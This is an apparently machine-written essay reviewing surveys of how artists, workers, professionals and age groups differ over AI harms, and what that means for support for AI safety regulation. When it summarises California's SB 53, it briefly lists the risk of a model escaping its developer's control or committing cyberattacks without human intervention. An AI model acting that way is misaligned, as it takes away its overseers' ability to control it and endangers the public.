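# How artists, programmers, lawyers and other groups differ over AI harms, and what this means for safety regulation

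## The groups, the harms and what surveys can show

Public unease about artificial intelligence (AI) has grown along with its use. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). People are concerned about different things. An illustrator may object that a company copied her drawings, a call-center worker may expect to lose his job, and an AI researcher may fear a system that nobody can switch off. Governments are deciding whether to adopt safety regulation, meaning binding rules on the developers of the most capable models, such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting or limits on development. Whether these rules pass and last depends partly on whether people with such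 different grievances will back the same law.

### Three worries and the laws they call for

Labor harm is the loss of jobs, pay or control over one's work because of AI. In October 2025 Amazon said it planned to cut as many as 14,000 corporate jobs and to seize the opportunity AI offered. Newsio's *New bipartisan bill would require companies to report AI job losses* (2025) used the announcement to illustrate the problem, but it does not establish that AI took those jobs, since a company can mention AI while cutting staff for other reasons. A bill by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would address that gap in knowledge by requiring major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the totals (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Three House members introduced their own version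 in June 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). The bill would count layoffs but not prevent them. Stronger labor laws would require notice, bargaining over new systems, or money for retraining.

The second complaint, copyright and consent, is that companies train AI on people's work, voice or likeness, or use AI to imitate them, without permission or payment. In July 2025, Hawley presided over a Senate hearing on training with copyrighted works, where he displayed quotations from Meta employees, as a FedScoop photograph shows. People with this complaint want licensing rules, a right to refuse, disclosure of training data, or legal control over digital copies of their voice and face. Licensing rules bring payment to people who own rights, so they offer little to workers whose employers own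 what they produce.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, including loss of human control or human extinction. One example is a model that gives an attacker expert help in making a biological weapon. California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the routes to harm that the law covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.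 According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, developers of these models must publish the results of their risk assessments and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The threshold of 50 casualties is far below extinction, so people who fear a bad cyberattack and people who fear the end of humanity can both support the law as written.

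Of these laws, only California's is safety regulation in the sense used above. An artist who tells a pollster she wants AI regulated may be thinking of licensing and have no opinion on incident reports. Groups can still form a coalition by backing the same measure for different reasons. SB 53 had the support of the Service Employees International Union and of several groups worried that AI could go rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

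The three worries do not cover everything people say about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to give the main reason in their own words. The most common answer, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Damage to accurate information came next at 18%, then doubts about people's ability to control AI at 17%, and criminal or other malicious use at 11%. Pew illustrated the 17% group with an answer from a man who thought society would be too slow to regulate, so the figure should not be read as a count of people who fear a machine takeover.

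### Why occupation and culture might matter

Self-interest is the obvious link between people's jobs and their worries about AI, and researchers usually study it through occupational exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. Findings about exposure can depend on how it is measured. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compared two exposure measures across 754 American occupations with 21 items on working conditions from O\*NET, a government database of job characteristics. On both measures, the more exposed jobs were less dull, dirty and dangerous. The pattern weakened after Yu adjusted for physical demands, education, training and wages, and on one measure it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposure also doesn't show whether workers would be glad to hand the tasks over, which Yu notes requires separate evidence on their preferences.

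Measures of job exposure to AI leave out ownership of past work, which can also give people a reason to object. A novelist who holds rights in books already written has a complaint against a company that copied them, even if demand for new novels never falls. Lawyers are in a different position because only license holders may practice law. The license protects them from competition with AI in a way that illustrators lack, but it also makes them answerable for the AI's mistakes.

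AI benefits the staff of AI companies, who earn salaries and often shares from it, and ordinary users, who save time. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations with AI, of which about 17,000 touched on AI's effect on work. About 63% of those scored as optimistic and about 2% as pessimistic, with the rest in between. Such data leave out people who refuse to use AI, but a survey can include them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 11% of non-users viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Heavy users also leaned negative, but less so, at 23% positive and 34% negative. The comparison doesn't show whether heavy users' more favorable views came before or after their use of AI.

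People who use AI more also tend to know more about it, so use and knowledge are easy to confuse. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on 5,154 adults recruited online, found that using AI raises people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Understanding how models work might make people worry less about them, or more. Many of the best informed also earn their living from AI, so when a survey finds them calm, it is hard to tell whether the reason is their knowledge or their financial interest.

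Cultural differences may also cut across these groups. Party has so far divided Americans less than usual on AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. Religion may matter too, though perhaps not in the same direction everywhere. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports survey answers about hypothetical AI that has experiences of its own. More religious members of the public were more likely to favor regulating or banning it now, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage it. Concern has risen quickly among young adults. Adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in 2021, at 31%, but by 2026 Pew Research Center found that 55% were concerned, about the same as in most older groups.

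Differences between countries are the hardest to study, because few researchers ask the same questions in several countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. About 10% compared countries, and 28% covered the United States. Two of the three worries have also had little direct study. Only eight of the studies dealt with art and design, and almost none dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking.

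### Who answered, and how many

In a probability sample, the pollster draws respondents at random from the population, usually from a list of home addresses, which makes it possible to estimate the survey's error. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers recruited through advertisements or rewards. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers to the same 2021 questionnaire from three samples of each kind with 28 official figures. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability samples and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, and the opt-in error reached 11.2 points among adults under 30. Part of the opt-in error came from people who answer "yes" regardless of the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability samples.

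Pew and NORC both run probability panels, so they have an interest in this debate. Dutwin (2025), who works at NORC, argues that opt-in samples often do well on national figures but become less stable within subgroups. Enns and Marshall (2026) also have an interest, since they work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample. Their paper, *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argues that random selection no longer signals accuracy. They have a point, because a pollster can choose addresses at random but cannot make people join. All three probability panels that Pew tested overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that politically engaged people were overrepresented. But accuracy within subgroups matters most when studying a single occupation, and there the evidence favors random samples.

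Much of what is known about artists, lawyers and other professions comes from a third source, the member survey, which covers only those members of a union, trade body or professional group who choose to reply. Suppose a union has 10,000 members and half fear for their jobs. If 15% of the fearful members reply and 5% of the others do, the union gets 1,000 replies, 750 of them from fearful members, and reports that 75% fear for their jobs. The usual margin of error for 1,000 replies is about three percentage points, but this result is 25 points too high. Such a survey may still be a fair guide to what the union will lobby for, since the members who reply are probably the ones who go to meetings.

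National samples avoid that bias but include few people from each group. For a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). In a sample of 2,000 that includes 40 artists (2%), the margin is about 2 points for the whole sample and about 15 for the artists. If 60% of those artists back a law, the true figure among artists could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. A comparison with 40 lawyers is less precise because both estimates have sampling error, and the gap between the two groups would have to exceed about 22 points to be statistically significant. Reducing the artists' margin to 5 points would take about 384 artists, and so a national sample of more than 19,000.

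That formula understates the margin of error in real polls, which lose precision when pollsters weight the answers to match the population. The AP-NORC Center (2026) reported a margin of 3.8 points for the 1,117 adults in its May 2026 poll, where the formula gives 2.9, and 8.7 points for the 219 independents among them. The same proportional increase would raise the artists' margin to about 20 points.

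### What the question was

Open survey questions let people answer in their own words, while closed ones give them a list to choose from. When pollsters asked voters after the 2008 presidential election which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list, but only 35% named it in answer to an open question, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. More people will likewise say they worry about jobs if a list includes "AI taking jobs" than if the question is open. Pew also warns that less educated respondents are more inclined to agree with a statement, so a gap between warehouse workers and lawyers on an agree-or-disagree item may come partly from differences in education.

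Concern is also different from salience, which is how much weight a person gives an issue compared with other issues. In July 2026 Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reported registered voters' answers to an open question about what they most wanted candidates to discuss. Economic issues drew 29%, government ethics and reform 9%, and immigration 7%. AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear on the chart, although a few weeks earlier 71% of adults had told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Some people who said "the economy" may have had AI in mind, but their answers don't show how many. By November, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving at most about three in ten for all other issues. A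 legislator can more easily defy a majority that worries about AI but votes on grocery prices than a few thousand people who care about one clause and will organize over it.

### Three tests of durable support

Durable support is support that survives a cost, a carve-out offered to one partner, and a change of events or of party in power.

Surveys can most easily test how a policy's drawbacks affect support for it. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, according to Pew Research Center. The size of that drop can't be applied to AI, but a question that asks only about "regulating AI" has the same weakness as the first version, because it mentions no drawbacks. Researchers can include them in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features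 vary at random, and use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey by researchers in Stockholm and Gothenburg, includes such an experiment.

A carve-out is an exemption written into a law to satisfy one group. It tests a coalition because a partner that gets what it wanted may have less reason to keep supporting the others. The service employees' union backed California's bill alongside people who fear rogue AI. It is unclear whether the union would have kept lobbying for incident reports if legislators had offered it a separate concession on layoffs.

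Events can change opinion quickly. In Gallup figures reported in *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026), the share of Americans naming immigration as the country's most important problem was 19% in December 2025, 10% in January and 20% in February. Opinion also depends on who holds power. Gallup found that Democrats named government as the top problem far more often under President Trump than they mostly had under earlier presidents. Opinion on AI has not yet been through such shifts. In July 2026, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest such share among the 12 policy areas Pew Research Center asked about. Support for AI rules may therefore be unusually free of party loyalty, or it may be unformed, and polls taken before either party has adopted the issue cannot show which. Better evidence on this question, and on carve-outs, is how groups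 later voted, what they lobbied for, and whether they were still involved when the next bill came up.

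## National surveys: does a person's job predict support for regulation?

A person's job helps predict whether they fear losing it to AI, but is much less useful for predicting whether they want AI regulated. The main evidence on regulation is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for which the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. The evidence on fear comes mostly from other surveys, whose questions differ so much that their results must be compared with care.

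### Choosing between imaginary proposals

The survey company Dynata recruited an opt-in sample of at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would draw them up, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. About 39% of respondents failed a question meant to catch people who weren't reading, but the results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left them out.

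They report each feature's marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over the proposals' other features. Respondents had to pick one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 0.5. Proposals aimed at safety had a marginal mean of about 0.56, and proposals aimed at innovation about 0.44, a gap of 12 percentage points.

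That gap understates how often respondents chose safety when it competed with innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same goal, and because one of them had to win, these pairs pull both marginal means toward 0.5. If respondents chose safety over innovation a share p of the time in the other 57%, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p = 0.56, which makes p about 0.61, or roughly three times in five. The goal had less effect on ratings. A safety goal raised a proposal's rating by 0.22 on the seven-point scale, and even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint.

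Respondents cared less about who made the rules and where they applied. They preferred government to technology firms by about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same. The preference for government was about 5 points for policing and 3 for warfare, but less than 1 point for AI at work, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They gave these answers just after reading an introduction that mentioned AI replacing people in call centers, warehouses, accounting, translation and programming. They still favored safety by 12 points for AI at work.

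The countries differed more than the settings did. The last two columns show differences between marginal means, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 | 5 |
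| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3* |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 |
| India | 4.77 | 3* | 2* |
| China | 5.59 | 1* | 10 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but had the weakest preference for safety. People who support AI regulation in a survey may therefore want rules that help the industry grow. Americans and Britons mostly meant something closer to protection, at least when the alternative was innovation. They were not asked whether they would give up anything more specific, such as a cheaper service or a new factory.

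### Education, income and age

Lundgren and Tallberg used a regression to estimate how support for regulation in general varies with each characteristic while holding the others constant. They measured support with the seven-point question on whether AI requires regulation. People with a middle level of education scored 0.50 points higher than those with little education, and people with a high level scored 0.66 points higher. High earners scored 0.62 points above low earners, and people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points above those aged 18 to 34. The real education gap may be larger, since less educated people agree more readily with any statement. But in some countries the estimate is based on few people with little education. They made up only 3% of the British sample, about 60 respondents, and the weights counted some of them about 16 times.

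Occupation made no detectable difference to support for regulation. Compared with people outside the labor force, professionals and managers scored 0.08 points lower, manual workers 0.09 lower, and skilled non-manual workers 0.01 lower, all well within sampling error. Left-right ideology did not matter either.

Better-off people wanted regulation more, but one group of them cared less about what Lundgren and Tallberg called safety. The two researchers compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points narrower among the elite, while the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points wider. If that is right, the people most likely to know a legislator are keen on government rules but less keen on rules meant for protection.

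I would not rely on it much, and neither result separates the effect of a person's job from that of their degree or salary. Country could also explain some of the elite's difference. In the Indian sample 48% of respondents were in the high-income band, and in the Chinese sample 35%, against about 13% in the American, British and German samples. India and China had the two weakest preferences for safety, and China had by far the strongest preference for government. Pooling the seven countries would therefore make the elite look less supportive of safety and more supportive of government, even if rich and poor agreed within each country.

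### What the null result can and cannot show

The sample was large enough to detect a sizeable difference between occupations. The 95% confidence interval for professionals and managers runs from about −0.24 to +0.08, and the one for manual workers is nearly the same. Both intervals are narrow compared with the 0.66 points associated with a high level of education. An office manager and a machine operator with the same education, income and views on AI's risks would probably give much the same answer on whether AI requires regulation.

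Office managers and machine operators usually differ in education and income. In the regression, a respondent with high levels of both scores about 0.4 points above one with middling levels of both, so a simple average by occupation would probably show more support among professionals. The regression also held constant how risky people thought AI was. If a translator wants AI regulated because watching it take over her work convinced her it was dangerous, the regression attributes her support to her view of the risk and none of it to her job. This is a sensible way to test whether occupation matters beyond everything else, but it can hide the way a job might matter most, by changing how risky people think AI is.

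The job categories are also broad. Respondents chose among 12 kinds of work, and Lundgren and Tallberg merged the answers into four classes, one of them for people outside the labor force. An illustrator, a programmer and a lawyer would probably all have chosen "Professional". If illustrators wanted strict rules and programmers wanted none, their answers could cancel out, and the class would look average. Even without the merging, a sample of about 2,000 people per country has too few illustrators to analyze separately.

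The question covered only whether AI "requires regulation", so groups with the same average could still disagree about which law to pass.

Lundgren and Tallberg take the lack of occupational differences as a sign that concern about job loss is widely shared across groups. That may be true, but their regression measured support for regulation, not worry about jobs. They consider the analysis exploratory because they had not committed to it before seeing the data. Surveys that asked workers about their own jobs do find differences between occupations.

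### Who fears for their own job

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, which sells AI, supported the survey and employs Jacobs, who also works at Oxford. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work, so office workers have reason to feel newly exposed. The Indian sample may inflate the difference because it was online, 84% white-collar and more worried about automation than the others, so including it adds many worried office workers and few manual ones.

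In April 2026, Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in Britain, including 1,215 workers, for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Among workers with higher education, 45% were worried about AI replacing their own job, compared with 34% of those without. Graduates were also more likely to look forward to AI making their job easier or more interesting (41%, compared with 28% of non-graduates). Both the worry and the enthusiasm seem to come from working closely with AI.

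For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 21% among workers in occupations more exposed to AI and 16% among those in less exposed occupations. It was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

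AI users who spent ten more hours a week with AI put their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher on average. This compares users in the same broad occupational group, such as legal or computer occupations, and of similar age, education, gender and race. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, so most differences in use correspond to only a point or two in the expected chance of job loss. Users with above-median fear of losing their job used AI less for writing (34% did, against 49% of the less fearful) and more for programming, mathematics and designing technology.

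Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by using it, and worry more when they see it do the core of their job. That seems plausible, but workers who are already worried may also practice with AI to stay employable, and companies planning cuts may push their staff to use it. Comparing workers within the same occupation cannot separate these explanations.

*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a smaller American survey by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, found the opposite. Workers who did not use AI were 18 points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own career, and 31 points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs in general. The two studies define users differently. EIG counts people who use a chatbot only outside work as users, while Hartley and colleagues count them as non-users. EIG also asked whether AI was a threat or an opportunity for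 one's career and job satisfaction, which invites a general judgment of the technology, and people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, reported for the Associated Press that ethical opposition was a common reason workers did not use the AI tools available to them. On the narrower question of losing a job, the evidence favors Hartley and colleagues, because Gallup also found, in four waves from 2023 to early 2026, that frequent users feared displacement more, except among employees under well-structured management.

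EIG also broke down the variation in workers' worry about their own careers that its statistical model could explain. Beliefs, such as whether good jobs are hard to find and whether America still values hard work, accounted for about 45% of it. Use of AI accounted for 37% to 38%, and personal characteristics, including type of work, earnings, age and party, for only 16% to 17%. These percentages leave out the variation the model could not explain. The beliefs are also closely related to the worry itself, since a worker who is gloomy about the job market will often be gloomy about AI. Even so, the breakdown fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that perceived risk goes with support for regulation while broad occupation does not.

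How many workers are afraid depends on the wording and on how far ahead they have to look.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about AI and the respondent's own job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 2026 | 23,717 US employees | Very or somewhat likely to eliminate it within five years (with other automation) | 18% |
| EIG | More than 1,500 US workers | A threat to one's career | 24% |
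| Jacobs, June and July 2026 | 7,106 workers in four countries | At least somewhat likely to replace it within ten years | 37% |
| King's College London, April 2026 | 1,215 UK workers | Worried about AI replacing it | 38% |
| Hartley and colleagues, to March 2026 | US workers | Chance of losing it within two years | 20% on average |

Gallup's figure is the most trustworthy national estimate because it comes from a large probability sample. It has risen from 15% in 2025, and it was 23% at organizations that had adopted AI. In most Gallup waves, only 3% to 4% of workers thought they were very likely to lose their job. A minority with high estimates can pull up an average, so the 20% average from Hartley and colleagues doesn't mean that one worker in five expects to lose their job. More than half of the workers in their survey who did not use AI put the chance below 5%. *Worker Expectations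 about Automation and Generative AI Job Displacement Risk*, from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, also found that most workers put their own risk at 10% or less, with much higher estimates in certain fields.

*How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans from the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The survey left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Hartley and colleagues studied job advertisements and layoffs, and found no statistically significant worsening in occupations more exposed to AI. A 10-point rise in the share of workers predicted to use AI was associated with a 2.7% fall in advertisements, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%. When they measured exposure by actual AI use,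 they found a statistically significant fall of 11%, which they discount because struggling firms may be the ones that adopt AI. Their data on advertisements end in February 2025 and their data on layoffs end in November 2025, so they miss the past year.

Surveys so far have mostly measured respondents' fear of something that has not happened to them. Workers have not yet faced a wave of layoffs they could clearly trace to AI, so no survey has measured how one would affect opinion.

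### The change among young adults

Differences between age groups show how much fear of AI can diverge from support for regulating it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, no more than in 2023, but age groups had moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Excitement among adults under 30 fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

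Concern about jobs seems to be part of the reason. The share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%. It rose 12 points among adults under 30, to 73%, and 5 points among people 65 and over, to 63%. In Britain, King's College London found that 44% of workers aged 16 to 29 thought it likely that AI would force them to retrain for another career, compared with more than a third of those aged 30 to 44 and 16% of those aged 45 to 64.

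Yet in the seven-country survey, young people, who have the most working years ahead of them, were the least likely to say that AI requires regulation, and support rose steadily with age. The regression behind this result held perceived risk constant, so it may understate how much young people's worry adds to their support. It also pooled all seven countries, and young Americans may have become more favorable to regulation since December 2025.

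### From fear to rules

People worry much more about AI's effect on jobs in general than about its effect on their own job. In the EIG survey, 42% saw AI as a threat to jobs and 24% saw it as a threat to their own career. King's College London found that 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses, while 38% of workers worried about their own jobs. The general worry was also more evenly spread. It was 69% among both workers and young people, 68% among university students and 63% among employers, while worry about one's own job varied with education. Support for regulation is also spread evenly across job classes. I suspect that people who tell a pollster AI needs regulating are thinking mostly of what it may do to the country, and less of what it may do to them.

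Before presenting choices about workplace AI, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether AI at work would affect them personally, and whether for better or worse. Those who expected harm preferred safety to innovation more strongly than those who expected benefits. This is the closest thing to a direct link between workers' own prospects and the rules they want, but it does not show whether the expectation or the preference came first.

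The null result on occupation is compatible with a real effect of fear on support for regulation, because the resulting difference between classes could be too small for the survey to detect. Jacobs found that white-collar workers were more likely than other workers to be afraid, by about 12 percentage points. In the seven-country regression, people who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw it as a low risk. If fear for one's job had as large an effect, the difference between the classes would be roughly 0.12 × 0.63, or less than 0.08 points. A class would have had to differ by about 0.16 points for the result to be statistically significant. The small size of this estimate is also a reason to think that the effect, spread over classes this broad, is too small to matter much in an election.

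Workers who fear AI may also respond in ways unrelated to regulation. Gallup found that workers more anxious about AI taking their job were less satisfied, more burned out and more likely to intend to look for another. Jacobs asked workers what share of their salary, paid as a guaranteed income, would persuade them to quit. Those who thought AI was more likely to take their job asked for less, by 2 to 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived threat. That looks more like giving up than mobilizing, though pessimistic people may tend both to ask for less and to expect the worst. In the British part of the sample, workers who valued their job for more than its pay were especially likely to call the political system rigged if they expected AI to harm their industry. These workers may want AI companies restrained but doubt that any law will do it.

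Politicians can expect workers in every broad class to support a general promise of AI rules. But fear of layoffs probably won't win enough support to pass a law on the most capable models, because requiring incident reports to a state agency does not help a bookkeeper who expects to be replaced within five years.

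## Artists, writers and performers: consent, copyright and pay

An illustrator replaced by AI loses her job, as a bookkeeper would, but she has a further complaint because the company that built the AI may have used her drawings to do it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, gets its abilities from patterns in very large collections of existing work, and developers copied much of that work without asking. The children's illustrator Chris Haughton could get a squirrel in his style from the image generator Midjourney, and the cover of one of his books appeared 88 times in a single dataset, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. Paul Fleming, who leads the British performers' union Equity, finds it galling that such output competes with the people whose work or likeness it is based on, according to The Stage's *On the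 brink*.

Consent and lost work call for different remedies. Licensing would give rights holders payment and a say, but illustrators could still lose commissions to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures. Copyright does little to prevent this because it protects particular works, not styles. Some creators therefore want a new right. In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 94% wanted a "personality right" over their name, likeness and distinctive creative identity, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*.

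### The British surveys

In January 2026 five British organizations that together represent more than 80,000 people published *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Generative AI*. They were Equity, the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians, the Association of Illustrators and the Association of Photographers. The report draws on about 10,000 survey responses, according to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Among authors, 86% said AI had already reduced their earnings and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable. Some musicians reported losing up to 50% of their income. The organizations want AI companies to get consent before training, buy licenses, disclose their training data and pay for what they use.

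The five organizations wrote the report to influence policy. Isabelle Doran, chief executive of the Association of Photographers, told a meeting of freelance journalists that the government had commissioned an assessment of AI's economic impact and that creators feared it would consider only the opportunities, according to The Freelance's *This is for the future of humanity*. The organizations pooled surveys they had run over several years, so the 10,000 responses come from several samples taken at different times, and some are probably old. In the report, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators had lost commissions. These figures match the "third of translators and quarter of illustrators" in a Society of Authors survey from January 2024. That survey drew 787 replies from the society's 12,500 members and other authors, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators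 and quarter of illustrators losing*, so at most about 6% of members took part.

The results of the photographers' survey may depend heavily on who replied. The joint report used the 2025 edition, and the association repeated the survey in January 2026. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that about 600 of some 3,000 members replied, and that 58% of those had lost commissioned work to generative AI. The share among all members could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 2,400 who didn't reply had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. The reported share rose from 30% in September 2024 to 58% in early 2025, and was still 58% a year later. The market may have changed that quickly, but a change in who replied could also explain the jump.

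The money figures need even more care. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reported that the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, an increase of 142%. The Association of Photographers' press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), turned this into a 142% fall in income, which is impossible. PetaPixel put the total loss at £1,012 million, far more than 600 people could have lost at that average. Its total matches a loss of £34,900 for each of 29,000 photographers, which is 58% of Britain's roughly 50,000 professionals. This assumes that the members who replied are typical of the whole profession. The same respondents reported that their income had risen 10% over the year.

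The University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 agents, editors and other publishing staff between February and May 2025. In the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 39% said it had already cut their income and 85% expected it to do so. A third of the novelists used AI, mostly for tasks like looking up information, and 80% of all respondents agreed that it benefits parts of society. Cambridge was not campaigning, though its respondents also chose to take part. The 39% is less than half of the 86% that the creators' organizations reported for authors. Both groups write for a living in Britain, but "authors" may include copywriters, textbook writers and others whose work AI can more easily replace.

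Recruitment may also have skewed a survey by researchers outside Britain. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists, checking the portfolios or other credentials of those they found online. Of the 378, 99% disliked generative AI, 85% never used it in their work and 54% said it had reduced their income. The researchers recruited through a convention, trusted contacts and social media, and told artists the study was about AI's effects on the workplace. They acknowledge that this could have attracted people with strong, negative views.

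Companies that sell to artists get very different answers when they survey them. The photo-editing company VSCO surveyed 401 photographers (Digital Camera World, *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI*), and nearly half of the working professionals felt positive about AI (PetaPixel, *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI*, 2026). VSCO asked about all kinds of AI, including editing tools that don't compete with photographers. Moises, which sells AI tools for musicians, and Water & Music found that musicians who earn money from their work were far more likely to say AI had raised their income than lowered it.

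| Survey | Who answered | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World?* | Authors | 86% earned less |
| PetaPixel, on the Association of Photographers, January 2026 | About 600 of 3,000 members | 58% lost commissions |
| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 visual artists, mostly in North America | 54% earned less |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | 258 British novelists | 39% earned less |
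| Moises and Water & Music | Musicians who earn money from their work | Under 4% earned less, 26% earned more |

Even allowing for bias in the surveys, many illustrators, translators and photographers have clearly lost work, but the surveys can't show what share of each profession has.

### Who would accept a license

Among the photographers, 89.9% were not interested in licensing their images as training data. Doran put this down partly to anger. Members see little reason to sell licenses to companies that have already taken their pictures without paying, though some might reconsider if they were compensated first. Authors are more willing. In a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, 81% would welcome a collective license, under which one body sells permission for everyone and shares out the money, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In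 on AI Licensing in New Survey*. The society already collects royalties for its members, so they are used to such schemes, and it could expect to run this one. But the Cambridge novelists also favored collective licensing, which 48% chose, more than any alternative.

Writers' views on AI training also vary with how much they use AI. Nearly all the non-users in a 2025 survey were concerned about companies training AI on copyrighted text, but only 61% of advanced users were, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). A government that set up a collective license might therefore satisfy many writers but leave photographers dissatisfied and with fewer allies. The license would in effect be a carve-out, and fewer creators would have a reason to lobby for any wider law on AI.

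### What the earnings data show

Official statistics look less bleak than the surveys. Christos Makridis, who works at Arizona State University and Gallup, studied American artists' pay and employment from 2017 to 2024. He ranked artistic occupations from 0 to 1 by their exposure to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Composers and music directors scored 0.70, animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04, as he explains in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. He then estimated the effect of AI on pay as

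(change in pay in more exposed occupations) − (change in pay in less exposed occupations),

comparing the years before and after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. If both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference measures what AI did.

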